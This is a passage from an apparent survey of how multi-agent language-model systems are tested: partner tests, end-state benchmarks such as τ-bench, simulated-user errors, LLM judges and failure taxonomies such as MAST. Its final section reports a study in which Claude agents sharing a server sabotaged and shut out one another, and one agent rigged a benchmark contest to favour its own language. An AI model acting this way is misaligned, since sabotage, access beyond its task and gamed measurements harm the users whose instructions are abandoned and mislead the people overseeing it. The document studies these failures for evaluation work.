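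A copy can also make an agent look worse than it is, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4 in the maze experiments.

Researchers faced this problem before agents used language models. Melting Pot, a set of tests that DeepMind published in 2021, evaluates agents that learn games by trial and error. The agents train with one another, then play the same games with programs they didn't encounter in training. Only the rewards of the agents being tested count towards the score. These agents are the majority in some tests, and in others they join a group made up mostly of unfamiliar programs.

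In one of the games, players collect apples, but the apples stop growing unless someone cleans the river. A group that trained together may settle into a routine where some clean while others collect. The tests can place its members among strangers who never clean or who already do all the cleaning. Melting Pot has more than 80 such situations, and they revealed weaknesses that the training scores did not show.

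The Concordia contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference applied this approach to language-model agents. Concordia is Google DeepMind's software for simulations in which agents describe their actions in ordinary language. Entrants submitted agents, and the organisers tested how well each one cooperated with unfamiliar partners in situations such as negotiations, where the participants' interests only partly coincided. The agents were unreliable, particularly when they had to persuade others or enforce a shared rule.

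Current tests of working systems include parts of this approach. FLARE sometimes replaces the model behind one agent, so the others must work with a partner whose habits may differ. Huang and colleagues' faulty agents represent a partner from a careless or malicious supplier, and the other agents receive no warning. Masserini plans to develop testing agents that developers can insert into a team to create errors and rare situations.

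The choice of partners limits what such a test can show. Ten partners built on the same model may share most of their habits, so they could reveal less than three that differ in their model, instructions and conventions. Once developers have adjusted their agent to work with a partner, that partner no longer shows how the agent handles unfamiliar ones, so developers need to keep some partners out of everyday testing and use them only to check a finished version.

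## Benchmarks that grade the outcome of a dialogue instead of its route

Testing every link and every partner helps little unless the tester can tell which runs succeeded. A program can check a single reply by comparing it with an expected answer. But a dialogue has no single expected text, so many benchmarks ignore most of the conversation and check what it achieved.

### Why one good conversation is a poor answer key

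Suppose a tester records a good conversation in which an agent looks up a customer's order, offers a refund and issues it. In a later run, the agent checks the refund policy and asks what was wrong with the item before issuing the same refund. A step-by-step comparison with the recording would fail this run. Such a comparison can also pass a bad run, as it did with the wrong booking in the hotel example.

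Less strict comparisons measure how many words two texts share or how close their meanings are. Negi, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, note that scores based on shared words poorly match people's judgements of open dialogue, and that both methods need a reference reply. If a driver asks for a toll-free route to Munich's Marienplatz, several different replies could be correct, and a wrong one might differ from the reference only in one road name.

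Anthropic gave a similar reason in June 2025, when it described its multi-agent research system. Agents can take different valid routes to the same goal, so Anthropic recommended checking the final state when agents change files or records, and adding checkpoints for complex workflows. Its later guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, also recommends grading the result over the path.

### Grading without a fixed route

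There are three common alternatives to a reference conversation. The table applies each to a customer who wants to return one of two lamps:

| Method | What it examines | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| End-state check | The database after the run | The only change is a return of the right lamp, with the refund going to the right card |
| Milestones | Events during the run, in any order unless the order matters | The agent confirmed the customer's identity and recorded the return, and never opened another customer's order |
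| Rubric | The transcript, as read by an LLM judge | The agent explained the refund policy correctly and respected the customer's conditions |

Benchmarks differ in how much they check beyond the end state. According to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), AppWorld also tests for changes that nobody asked for. ToolSandbox checks for intermediate and final milestones and for a list of forbidden events.

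A rubric is the most flexible method, but its result depends on how the scores are combined. Negi and colleagues' judge gives a dialogue 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four qualities: following instructions, handling context, planning coherently and staying safe. A program scales each score to between 0 and 1, then averages the four with the share of the driver's goals that the assistant completed. The pass mark is 0.75, so a dialogue with full marks for the four qualities would pass with 0.8 even if the assistant completed none of the goals. A sensible judge would probably deduct points in that case, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

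### How τ-bench works

The most widely used family of end-state benchmarks began with *τ-bench* (2024), which has 165 customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a policy to follow and can read or change the database only through its tools. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

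In one task, the customer wants to return an item. The agent succeeds if the only change to the database is the return of that item from order W2890441, with the refund to a particular credit card, and if its messages include the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. It can look up other records, ask questions in any order and phrase its answers in any way.

The benchmark repeats each task and reports pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all k runs. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, ran every task four times and added a telecom domain, in which customers need help with their phones. Average success rates have risen a lot since then:

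| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, in 2025 | 56% | 74% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in 2026 | 87% | 81% | 85% |
| GLM-5.2, in 2026 | 87% | 81% | 98% |

The 2026 figures come from *J-tau*, for which Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark into Japanese and reran the English version. The tasks have changed somewhat since 2025, so the rows are not exactly comparable.

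Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the benchmark. Yano and colleagues found faults in 6 of the 50 airline tasks and 12 of the 114 shop tasks. In some, the customer's instructions did not specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent could match the expected database only by luck. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28% on the six faulty airline tasks but 95% on the 41 that needed no changes.

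They also found a scoring mistake. When an agent repeatedly returned an empty reply, the program treated this as a technical fault and left the run out of the average. The small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93% on the airline tasks with those runs left out, but 29% when the researchers counted them as failures.

Even a correct score near 100% applies only to the kinds of conversation in the benchmark. Keren and colleagues generated harder tasks for the same three domains, with vaguer, less cooperative customers and with misleading database records, such as a fully booked flight on the desired route. Gemini 3 Flash's scores fell from 82–94% on the original tasks to 28–61% on the new ones.

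### What it costs to work through a user

The telecom tasks also let researchers compare an agent working alone with one working through someone else. The agent controls the phone company's records, but only the customer can operate the phone. If mobile data isn't working because the phone is in airplane mode, the agent has to find the cause and ask the customer to turn airplane mode off. The simulated customer does this with a tool that changes the state of a simulated phone. At the end, a program checks whether the service works.

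Barres and colleagues built the tasks by combining small faults. Each fault has a function that causes it, the actions that fix it and a test that shows whether it is fixed. This produced 2,285 tasks, and they used 114 of them. A program confirmed that the listed actions solve each task and that an incomplete set of them does not.

They ran these tasks in three ways. In the ordinary version, the agent had to guide the customer. In the second, the agent received a written description of the problem and controlled every tool itself, including the tools on the customer's phone. In the third, the agent had to guide the customer but received the full list of actions that would solve the problem.

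GPT-4.1 succeeded on about 52% of the tasks alone but only 34% with a customer, a drop of 18 percentage points. The drop for o4-mini was 25 points. Having the solution in advance also helped both models, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1, so working out what to do was a separate difficulty from getting someone else to do it. On tasks that needed more than seven actions, the agents almost always failed with a customer, and the gap narrowed because they also did badly alone.

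The drop reflects more than the difficulty of giving instructions. The agent working alone received a summary of the problem and the criteria for success, which the other agent had to learn by asking. The simulated customer also made mistakes that prevented success, but these probably explain only a small part of the drop, since Barres and colleagues found them in 3 of 50 telecom dialogues.

For the best current models, most of this drop in success has disappeared, at least with such a customer. GLM-5.2 succeeds on 98% of the telecom tasks while guiding the customer, so it could gain at most two points by working alone. But the customer mostly does what the agent asks and doesn't have to plan anything. Barres and colleagues say they did not set out to study a full multi-agent problem. The result might not hold for two agents that each have to solve half of a task.

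### Follow-up requests that depend on the conversation

In τ-bench, the customer has a fixed goal from the start, but real users often decide what to ask next after reading an answer. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,620 dialogues built around such follow-ups. Each starts with a vague request. In one, the simulated user asks when an upcoming big game is, and reveals that it is a Lakers basketball game in October only if the agent asks. After the agent answers, the user makes a second request based on the conversation so far, and then a third.

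An LLM judge decides whether the agent fully met each request. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of nine models, succeeded on 69.6% of individual requests but completed all three requests in 39.8% of dialogues. If its successes were independent, it would have completed all three in about 34% of dialogues, so the successes were somewhat concentrated in the same dialogues. This may be because some problems are easier, or because an agent that finds the right tool early keeps using it.

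Every model did better on the first request than on either follow-up. For Opus 4.8, the success rates were 75%, 65% and 69%. The drop may partly reflect a flaw in the grading, because the judge is given only the tool results from the current request. In one dialogue, an agent correctly reported the contents of a user's cryptocurrency wallet. When the user asked for a breakdown, a second tool returned an empty list, and the agent repeated its earlier figures. The judge marked them as invented. They had come from the first tool, though the agent should have mentioned that the two tools disagreed.

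Judges also scored each dialogue for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. These quality scores ranked the models very differently from task success:

| Model | Quality score | Requests met | Dialogues with all three met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.82 (1st of 9) | 56.3% (8th) | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.81 (2nd) | 69.6% (1st) | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.69 (7th) | 67.9% (2nd) | 37.7% |

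The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.23. With nine models this is a rough estimate, and the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8, but individual dialogues show how a model can score high on quality without meeting the user's requests, or the reverse. In one, a user asked about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the tool's list of phone brands stopped at Lenovo. GPT-5.4 mini tried the list again and gave up on all three requests. It scored 0.93 for quality because it never contradicted its tools and made few calls. Opus 4.8 told the user that the database was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge. It met all three requests but scored only 0.60 for quality.

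Which agent did better depends on the job. A shop might prefer an agent that answers only when it has evidence from the shop's records. But a developer who relied on the quality score alone could choose an agent that behaves neatly yet often doesn't help.

### When the simulated user makes the mistake

End-state grading assumes the simulated user follows its instructions. If the user is supposed to return two items but ends the conversation after the first, the database will be wrong and the agent will fail even if it did its job well.

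Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Human reviewers of τ²-bench dialogues found a mistake by the simulated user in 40% of the shop dialogues and 47% of the airline dialogues. Most were harmless, but 12–13% of the dialogues contained one that prevented success. That rate was only 6% for telecom, where the simulated phone limits what the user can do and say. Later benchmarks report lower rates. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which adds banking tasks, found such a mistake in 4 of 194 dialogues. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) found 4 wrong answers among 312 replies, although a rate per reply will be lower than a rate per dialogue.

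Other recent tests are less reassuring. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), an ordinary simulated user failed to carry out 137 of 500 workflows as instructed, usually because it skipped a step, took steps out of order or switched to a fallback too early. An improved simulation method reduced the failures to 34. The agent did not cause these failures, since it chose the right tool more than 99.9% of the time.

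In 342 runs of the Japanese shop tasks, GLM-5.2 failed 63 times. Yano and colleagues used an LLM judge to identify the source of each failure, and it attributed 36 to the simulated customer, 23 to the agent and 4 to the evaluation. In most of its mistakes, the customer ended the conversation too soon. When the researchers gave the customer its general guidelines in English instead of Japanese and left the agent unchanged, the failures attributed to the customer fell to 12 and the agent's success rate rose from 82% to 89%.

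*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested this effect by keeping GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and changing only the model that played the user. Across seven user models, the agent's average score ranged from 64% to 80%. On the shop tasks it ranged from 59% to 89%, a larger gap than the one between many competing agents. Each task ran only once per user model, but chance alone is unlikely to produce gaps this large.

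A simulated user can also make the test too easy. In Jain and Sandhu's study, the simulated user's most common mistake was giving information before the agent asked for it. One user opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." Such early disclosures barely changed the success rate, but in successful runs the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it passed without doing all the work the task was meant to test. The user broke some instruction in 24% of the agent's successful runs. *SEATauBench* (2026) therefore labels serious user mistakes by whether they helped or hindered the agent.

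A simulated user that follows its instructions perfectly can still be unrealistic. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the original 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The people gave less information at once than the models did, complained more openly and wrote shorter messages. 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

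The bias can also work against the agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

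Human users also cause some failures. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), an agent succeeded in 61% of conversations with human users, or 75% after the researchers removed failures caused by the user or the test environment. The 75% figure is a better measure of the agent's own ability, but a company would experience a success rate closer to 61%.

Testers can reduce these problems by checking the user as well as the agent. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, checks for user mistakes that could spoil the final database, such as accepting a more expensive flight than the instructions allow. Testers can also repeat the benchmark with several simulated users and a small sample of people to see whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

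For a team of agents, how to score a partner's mistakes depends on why the partner is in the test. If the tester pairs the booking agent with the research agent it will actually work with, the research agent's mistakes belong in the team's score. If the partner is a stand-in for another company's agent, the tester should count its mistakes separately, because they are weak evidence about the real team.

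### How well LLM judges agree with people

Judges are most useful when there is no single correct end state, as with a research report or a travel plan. Studies usually measure how well judges agree with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If two graders each pass half the dialogues, they would agree on 50% of them by chance, so agreement on 84% would give a kappa of (0.84 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.68.

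Gholami and colleagues report that figure for their judge of task success. For the five aspects of dialogue quality, kappa was 0.53, so the evidence for the quality ranking is weaker. That ranking also measures something other than task success.

Negi and colleagues had 12 people score 37 conversations with an in-car assistant. The two best model judges, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, agreed with these people at an average kappa of 0.68, slightly above the 0.65 that the people reached with each other. Four other models reached between 0.57 and 0.60. These conversations had at most ten exchanges, so the results may not hold for transcripts with hundreds of messages and tool calls.

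Average agreement can also hide a consistent bias. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on how human it seemed and whether they would use it again, but was slightly stricter about whether it had completed the task. Averaging over more dialogues would not remove such a bias.

A judge can also mark an agent down for a correct answer. In one ToolTurns dialogue, a user asked for the Pacific time of a meeting in late September. The tool didn't account for daylight saving time and returned a time that was an hour too early. Opus 4.8 corrected the error, but the judge failed the request because the agent's answer didn't match the tool's.

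When a program can check a fact, using the program is safer than relying on an LLM judge. Jain and Sandhu used a program to check whether the simulated user had taken the actions it should have taken on its phone. In 54 of 658 telecom runs, the user had missed at least one action. The LLM judge had found nothing wrong with the user's behaviour in 23 of those 54.

### Good results from bad routes

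An end-state check has the opposite weakness from a reference conversation, because it accepts every route to the right result, including careless and harmful ones. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, call a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning a false positive, because the agent may not get it right again.

Repeated runs can expose luck. If an agent guesses which of a customer's two cards to refund, it has a 50% chance of passing once but only a 6% chance of passing four times in a row. Repeated runs don't help when the agent does the same harmful thing every time. An agent that opens ten other customers' orders before finding the right one leaves the same database as an agent that opens only the right one. Being rude or giving false reasons for a delay doesn't change the database either. A list of forbidden events can catch some of these cases, but only those the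 tester thought of.

Users often disagree with the end-state result. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered the task unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the conversations that τ-bench passed, and successful in 71% of those it failed. Some of this disagreement comes from faulty tasks in the original benchmark. In other cases, the customer may be the wrong judge, since someone who receives a refund against company policy will probably be satisfied. The database shows that the refund was wrong, but evaluators need the transcript to tell whether the agent misread the policy, ignored it or gave in to a persistent customer.

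## Studies that read the transcripts of failed runs

A benchmark score shows how often a team of agents fails but not what goes wrong. To find out, researchers read the transcripts of many runs and label the mistakes. This produces a taxonomy (a list of defined failure types) and a count of how often each type occurs.

### How researchers build a list of failure types

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known list of failure types, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Expert annotators started with 150 transcripts and no fixed set of labels. They noted what had gone wrong in each run, grouped similar notes into types and kept reading until new transcripts added no new types. Social scientists call this approach grounded theory.

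A failure type is useful only if different readers apply it in the same way. Three annotators therefore labelled the same few transcripts separately, discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions, then repeated the process with new transcripts. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, a measure that corrects for chance. People who had not helped refine the definitions would probably agree less.

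Labelling every run by hand would take too long, since a single transcript can have more than 15,000 lines. Cemri and colleagues gave an LLM judge their definitions of the failure types and some labelled examples, and it matched the experts' labels with 94% accuracy. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77 because most failure types are absent from most runs. If two graders each mark a type as present in about 15% of runs, they agree about 74% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of (0.94 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) = 0.77. With 14 types per run, an error rate of 6% means almost one wrong decision per run on average.

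Judges are less reliable without such careful definitions. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, gave three additional models the team's final answer and the correct answer, and asked them to explain the failures. The models often disagreed about the specific cause. Failed runs often finished without an error message, so a developer can't find them by searching the logs for errors.

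### The 14 failure types in MAST

The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* covers more than 1,600 runs from seven open-source frameworks. Some imitate a software company, with agents as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. Others solve maths problems, use apps or search the web. The percentages below are shares of all labels, and one run can have several.

| Group | Failure type | Share of labels |
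|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating steps that are already done | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the agent's assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting differently from one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
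| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation for no reason | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.9% |
| Verification (24%) | Checking the result incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking it incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending the task too early | 6.2% |

In one example, a user asked ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, for a chess game that accepts standard notation such as "Qd4". The finished game accepted only pairs of coordinates. ChatDev's reviewing agents could also approve a game because its code compiled, without checking that it followed the rules of chess.

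In another run, a supervisor agent tried to log in to a service through a phone agent. The phone agent didn't tell the supervisor what kind of username the service required, and the supervisor didn't ask. They tried several times and then gave up. This run fits two types of failure, withholding information and not asking for clarification.

### Which of these failures a unit test could catch

The largest type of failure in the second group happens within a single agent, although the group's name implies failures between agents. In this type, an agent acts differently from its own reasoning. For example, it might conclude that it should search for a file and then edit a different file. Without this type, the group's share of failures falls from 32% to 19%.

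The definitions suggest that a per-agent unit test could catch five of the failure types fairly directly. A tester can check whether an agent follows the task, keeps to its role and does what it has just decided to do. Giving a reviewer agent a program with a known bug would show whether it skips checks or does them incorrectly. These five types make up 44% of the labels.

Most of the others depend on a conversation, but a scripted one may be enough. For instance, a tester can give an agent a long history and see whether it repeats a finished step, or send it an ambiguous request and see whether it asks a question. After reading the login transcript, a tester could write a unit test that gives the phone agent the wrong kind of username and checks that it reports the problem, but few testers would have thought of that test before the failure.

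We can't use MAST to count emergent failures, because Cemri and colleagues did not run unit tests on each agent, and the same label can apply to an emergent failure or an ordinary defect. Most of the labels also name something an agent did wrong. In the hotel example, both agents followed their instructions, so someone labeling the transcript would have to choose an imperfect label such as "not asking for clarification".

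### What happened when researchers tried repairs

Changing a system and testing it again is a better way to find out whether a suspected cause matters than labelling what happened in a run. Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of repair on ChatDev and on a maths team built with the AG2 framework. The first was clearer prompts, which gave ChatDev's chief executive the final say and added a section on checking the answer for the maths team. The second was a new team structure, which let ChatDev repeat its review until the chief technology officer was satisfied and gave the maths team a separate solver, coder and verifier.

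| System and test | Original | Clearer prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small software projects | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short programming exercises | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| Maths team with GPT-4 | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| Maths team with GPT-4o | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The largest gain was on software projects, but it is also the least certain. The percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes on 32 tasks, so the difference of five tasks could easily be due to chance. Even with the new structure, ChatDev failed on most of the projects. For the maths team with GPT-4, rewriting the prompt helped more than adding a specialist to check the work.

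### Debates that end with the wrong answer

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied a different kind of dialogue, in which three to seven agents debate the same question. In most of the debates, each agent first answers alone and states how confident it is. They then read each other's answers and explanations and may change their own answers, for up to five rounds in total. The debate ends when the agents agree. If they never do, a moderator chooses the answer.

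The researchers ran 7,300 debates on programming tasks and on questions about medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects. The final answer was wrong in 3,543 of them, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round. A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised each of these failures and suggested labels. The researchers had chosen six broad categories in advance, and they used language models to help develop more specific types from the suggested labels.

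To check the results, three people labelled each of 200 randomly chosen failures. Before seeing the taxonomy, they described what had gone wrong in their own words, and 93% of the errors they described fitted one of its specific types. Compared with the final human labels, the automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.91 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the specific types. An F1 score is 1 if the labels match exactly, and it falls when the program misses labels or adds wrong ones.

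| Category | Share of failed debates | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery: not correcting an error or keeping a correction | 95% | 34% |
| Consensus: agreeing too early or in an unstable way | 83% | 27% |
| Coordination: poor moderation or division of roles | 53% | 12% |
| Tools and evidence: missing or misusing evidence | 45% | 11% |
| Reasoning: misunderstanding the question or guessing | 43% | 12% |
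| Communication: not sharing or challenging information | 14% | 3% |

The two most common specific types of failure were keeping a wrong interpretation after it was challenged (62% of failed debates) and agreeing without checking the answer (60%).

The 95% for recovery is less informative than it looks. A standard debate continues past the first round only if the agents disagree, and every debate in this sample ended with the wrong answer. So in almost all of them, the agents disagreed and then failed to reach the right answer, which is close to the definition of a recovery failure.

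These debates also can't produce an emergent failure in the strict sense. If every agent gives the right answer alone, they all agree in the first round and the debate ends with that answer. If a debate fails after several rounds, at least one agent got the question wrong or couldn't answer it on its own.

### When the errors began and how correct minorities lost

The number of labelled errors peaked in the second round, just after the agents first saw their partners' answers. Pitre and colleagues conclude that many failures emerge at this point. They plot the counts by round but don't state what share of failures began then.

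Their data on majorities suggest that the trouble usually started before the discussion. On the six sets of questions that didn't involve programming, 40.6% of debates began without a correct majority and ended with the wrong answer, while 3.6% began with a correct majority and ended wrong. About 92% of the failed debates therefore lacked a correct majority at the start.

Discussion helped more often than it harmed. In 20.7% of all debates, the group began without a correct majority but ended with the right answer. That is about a third of the debates that began without a correct majority. Much of this gain came from medical questions, where only 7% of debates began with a correct majority, perhaps because many agents gave no clear answer at first. Averaged with equal weight across the other five sets, discussion corrected the majority in 14% of debates and turned a correct majority wrong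 in 4%. Ethics questions were the exception, with 3% corrected and 12% turned wrong.

Agents who were right but outnumbered usually lost, especially in larger teams:

| Number of agents | Debates where a correct minority prevailed | Debates where a correct minority lost | Share of these minorities that lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9% | 11.4% | 59% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 14.7% | 78% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 17.7% | 88% |

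This table leaves out cases where the group correctly overruled a wrong minority, so a developer can't conclude from it that agents should listen to minorities more often. The agents' stated confidence is a poor guide to which side is right. It rose by an average of 10 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by less than 6 in those that ended with a right one. By the last round, it averaged 89% when the final answer was wrong and 93% when it was right.

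### Whether successful debates contain the same errors

Reading only failed runs can make a harmless habit look like a cause of failure. Agents that agree quickly in 60% of failed debates might also do so in 60% of successful ones. Pitre and colleagues therefore had a model label 500 successful debates without telling it that they had succeeded. The model found at least one error in 91% of them.

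| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Agreeing without checking | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong interpretation | 8% | 60% |

The researchers conclude that agents make similar mistakes in successful and failed debates but recover from them only in the successful ones. However, the researchers used different procedures to label the two groups. For the failed debates, they told the model that the answer was wrong and asked it to explain why. This could have made it more likely to label an agreement "premature" or an interpretation "wrong".

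A second comparison in the same study avoids this problem. It used 152 pairs of debates, each pair with one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question, and the labelling model wasn't told which was which. Premature agreement and failure to resolve a disagreement were each almost equally common in correct and incorrect debates. The definitions differed somewhat from the original ones, so the two comparisons don't directly contradict each other. Still, much of the large gap in the table may come from harder questions or from labelling done with the outcome visible.

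Pitre and colleagues also trained an early-warning program on the paired debates. It uses changes in the agents' answers and confidence to predict whether they are about to agree prematurely. Its predictions were correct for 66% of the debates, compared with 56% for a program that never gives a warning. But if premature agreement is as common in correct debates as in incorrect ones, even an accurate warning does little to help predict whether the answer will be wrong.

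Changing one feature of the team at a time provides better evidence about causes. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven, assigning roles, and adding a supervisor each made no significant difference.

### Why the two studies found different problems

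System design is the largest group in MAST, with 44% of the labels, whereas failed debates are mostly labelled as problems of recovery and consensus. Part of the difference arises because the MAST figure is a share of labels, while the figure for recovery, 95%, is a share of debates. Recovery accounts for 34% of the labels given to those debates.

Debates also differ from most systems in MAST, which divide a job between roles, so an agent can repeat a finished step or fail to notice that the job is done. These problems have little chance to occur in a debate, because every agent answers the same question and the software decides when to stop. But the group has to agree on one answer, which a team that builds software in stages may never need to do.

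Readers using different lists of labels would classify the same transcript differently. MAST has no category for consensus, so if three agents wrongly overruled a fourth, a reader might choose "ignoring another agent's input" or "checking the result incorrectly". A reader using CooperBench would instead choose among three causes, which are wrong expectations, broken commitments and poor communication.

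*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) shows how much a list of failure types depends on the systems it was drawn from. It describes agents that work for different people or companies and keep their information private. Because each agent has its own context, three of MAST's types do not occur there (repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation). These three make up 21% of MAST's labels. Other types change their meaning. For example, MAST counts withholding information as a failure, but an agent that doesn't tell a seller its customer's maximum budget is doing its job.

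Both studies rarely found agents failing to share information. Withholding accounts for 0.9% of MAST's labels, and poor information sharing appeared in 0.9% of the failed debates. In the hidden-profile experiments, by contrast, groups did far better once every agent had to disclose its facts. One reason for the difference is that many of the debating agents started with the same information. Another is that an omission is harder to notice in a transcript than a wrong statement, because the reader has to know what each agent knew.

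Both sets of transcripts come mostly from models well behind the current best. MAST relies heavily on GPT-4o, and the debates used open-weight models, some of them very small. Failures between agents have not disappeared, since pairs of newer models in CooperBench still did worse than single agents when they could only exchange messages. But the mix of failures may have changed, because a stronger model might repeat fewer steps and still misunderstand its partner. The definitions of the failures may therefore stay useful for longer than the percentages. In work with IBM Research, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied the definitions to agents that handle IT problems, such as diagnosing a service failure.

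### Two figures that circulate without their context

Articles for developers often quote two much broader statistics. One is that 67% of failures in systems with real users come from interactions between agents. *The Composition Testing Gap*, on tianpan.co, attributes this figure to unnamed research.

The 67% figure has no identifiable source. The post's reference list includes MAST, which studied benchmark runs and put 32% of its labels in the group for misalignment between agents. The other two groups add up to 68%, so someone may have used their total by mistake, but this is only a guess. The list also includes *Multi-Agent System Reliability*, an article by Maxim AI, which sells monitoring tools. The article describes many ways agents can interfere with each other in production but doesn't give the figure.

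The other statistic is that 41% to 87% of multi-agent systems fail in production. *Why Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail and How to Prevent Cascading Errors* (Wells, 2025) gives this range for 1,642 runs of "production multi-agent systems". *68% of Multi-Agent Deployments Fail Within 72 Hours* (Kim) also presents it as a production failure rate.

The range comes from MAST, for which Cemri and colleagues ran open-source frameworks on benchmark tasks, not in production. The frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Different frameworks had different tasks, so the range partly reflects how hard the tasks were. Wells adds that these rates apply to systems "without proper orchestration", but several of the frameworks had a fixed workflow or an agent in charge.

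Kim also blames 79% of breakdowns on ambiguous specifications and unstructured coordination. This matches the sum of two group shares from an earlier version of MAST, quoted in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026): 41.77% for specification issues and 36.94% for misalignment between agents. But "specification issues" was the old name for the system design group, which also includes repeated steps and lost conversation history. An agent can make those mistakes even when its instructions are clear.

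## Open-ended simulations and deployed systems

Most of the transcripts behind these lists of failures come from short tasks with a known answer. A deployed agent may run for weeks, keep notes from one day to the next and share a server with agents it has never met. Some problems appear only under those conditions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes an agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept replying to messages it had already answered because the instructions contained no stopping rule, a problem that a test with only one inbox check would have missed.

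To find such problems, researchers can put agents in a shared environment and watch them, or collect records of systems already in use. This can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but researchers have much less control than in an experiment. They usually have no baseline for how each agent performs alone, and several things may change at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a failure or how often it would happen again.

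### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic published one of the better controlled studies in August 2026. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a program on a shared server in a different programming language. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine, and at first none knew about the others. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 with each model.

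With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent shuts the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to take part any longer |
| Truce | All the agents agree on a resolution, such as standing down |
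| Not settled | The conflict continues until time runs out |

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes, or about 118 of 120. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and each model left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled most of their conflicts within two hours.

Some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 count as truces even though one agent shut the others out before reversing this and negotiating. An end-state check similarly passes a run that reached the right result by a harmful route.

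A truce also does not mean that the agents did what their users wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then handed over the code and abandoned their own instructions. In many other truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene, which seems better because only a person could say which language the program should use.

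The task made part of this failure unavoidable, because the agents were competing to replace the same program and could not all succeed, however well they cooperated. But the task did not require sabotage, and it can't explain why the same instructions usually led to a truce with one model and to force or stalemate with others.

Whether the sabotage was an emergent failure depends on how each agent behaves in unit tests. A tester could give one agent the same job and have a simple script keep undoing its changes. If the agent retaliates against the script, it has a defect that a per-agent test can catch. If it reports the problem to its user in that test but retaliates against live agents, the failure is emergent. Anthropic doesn't report a test like this. It also doesn't report a comparison in which all three agents had the same target language, which would help separate the effect of conflicting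 goals from the effect of sharing a server.

Anthropic designed the trial after seeing similar behaviour in real deployments, so the situation is not purely artificial. How often it arises in practice is unknown.

### When copies make the same choice

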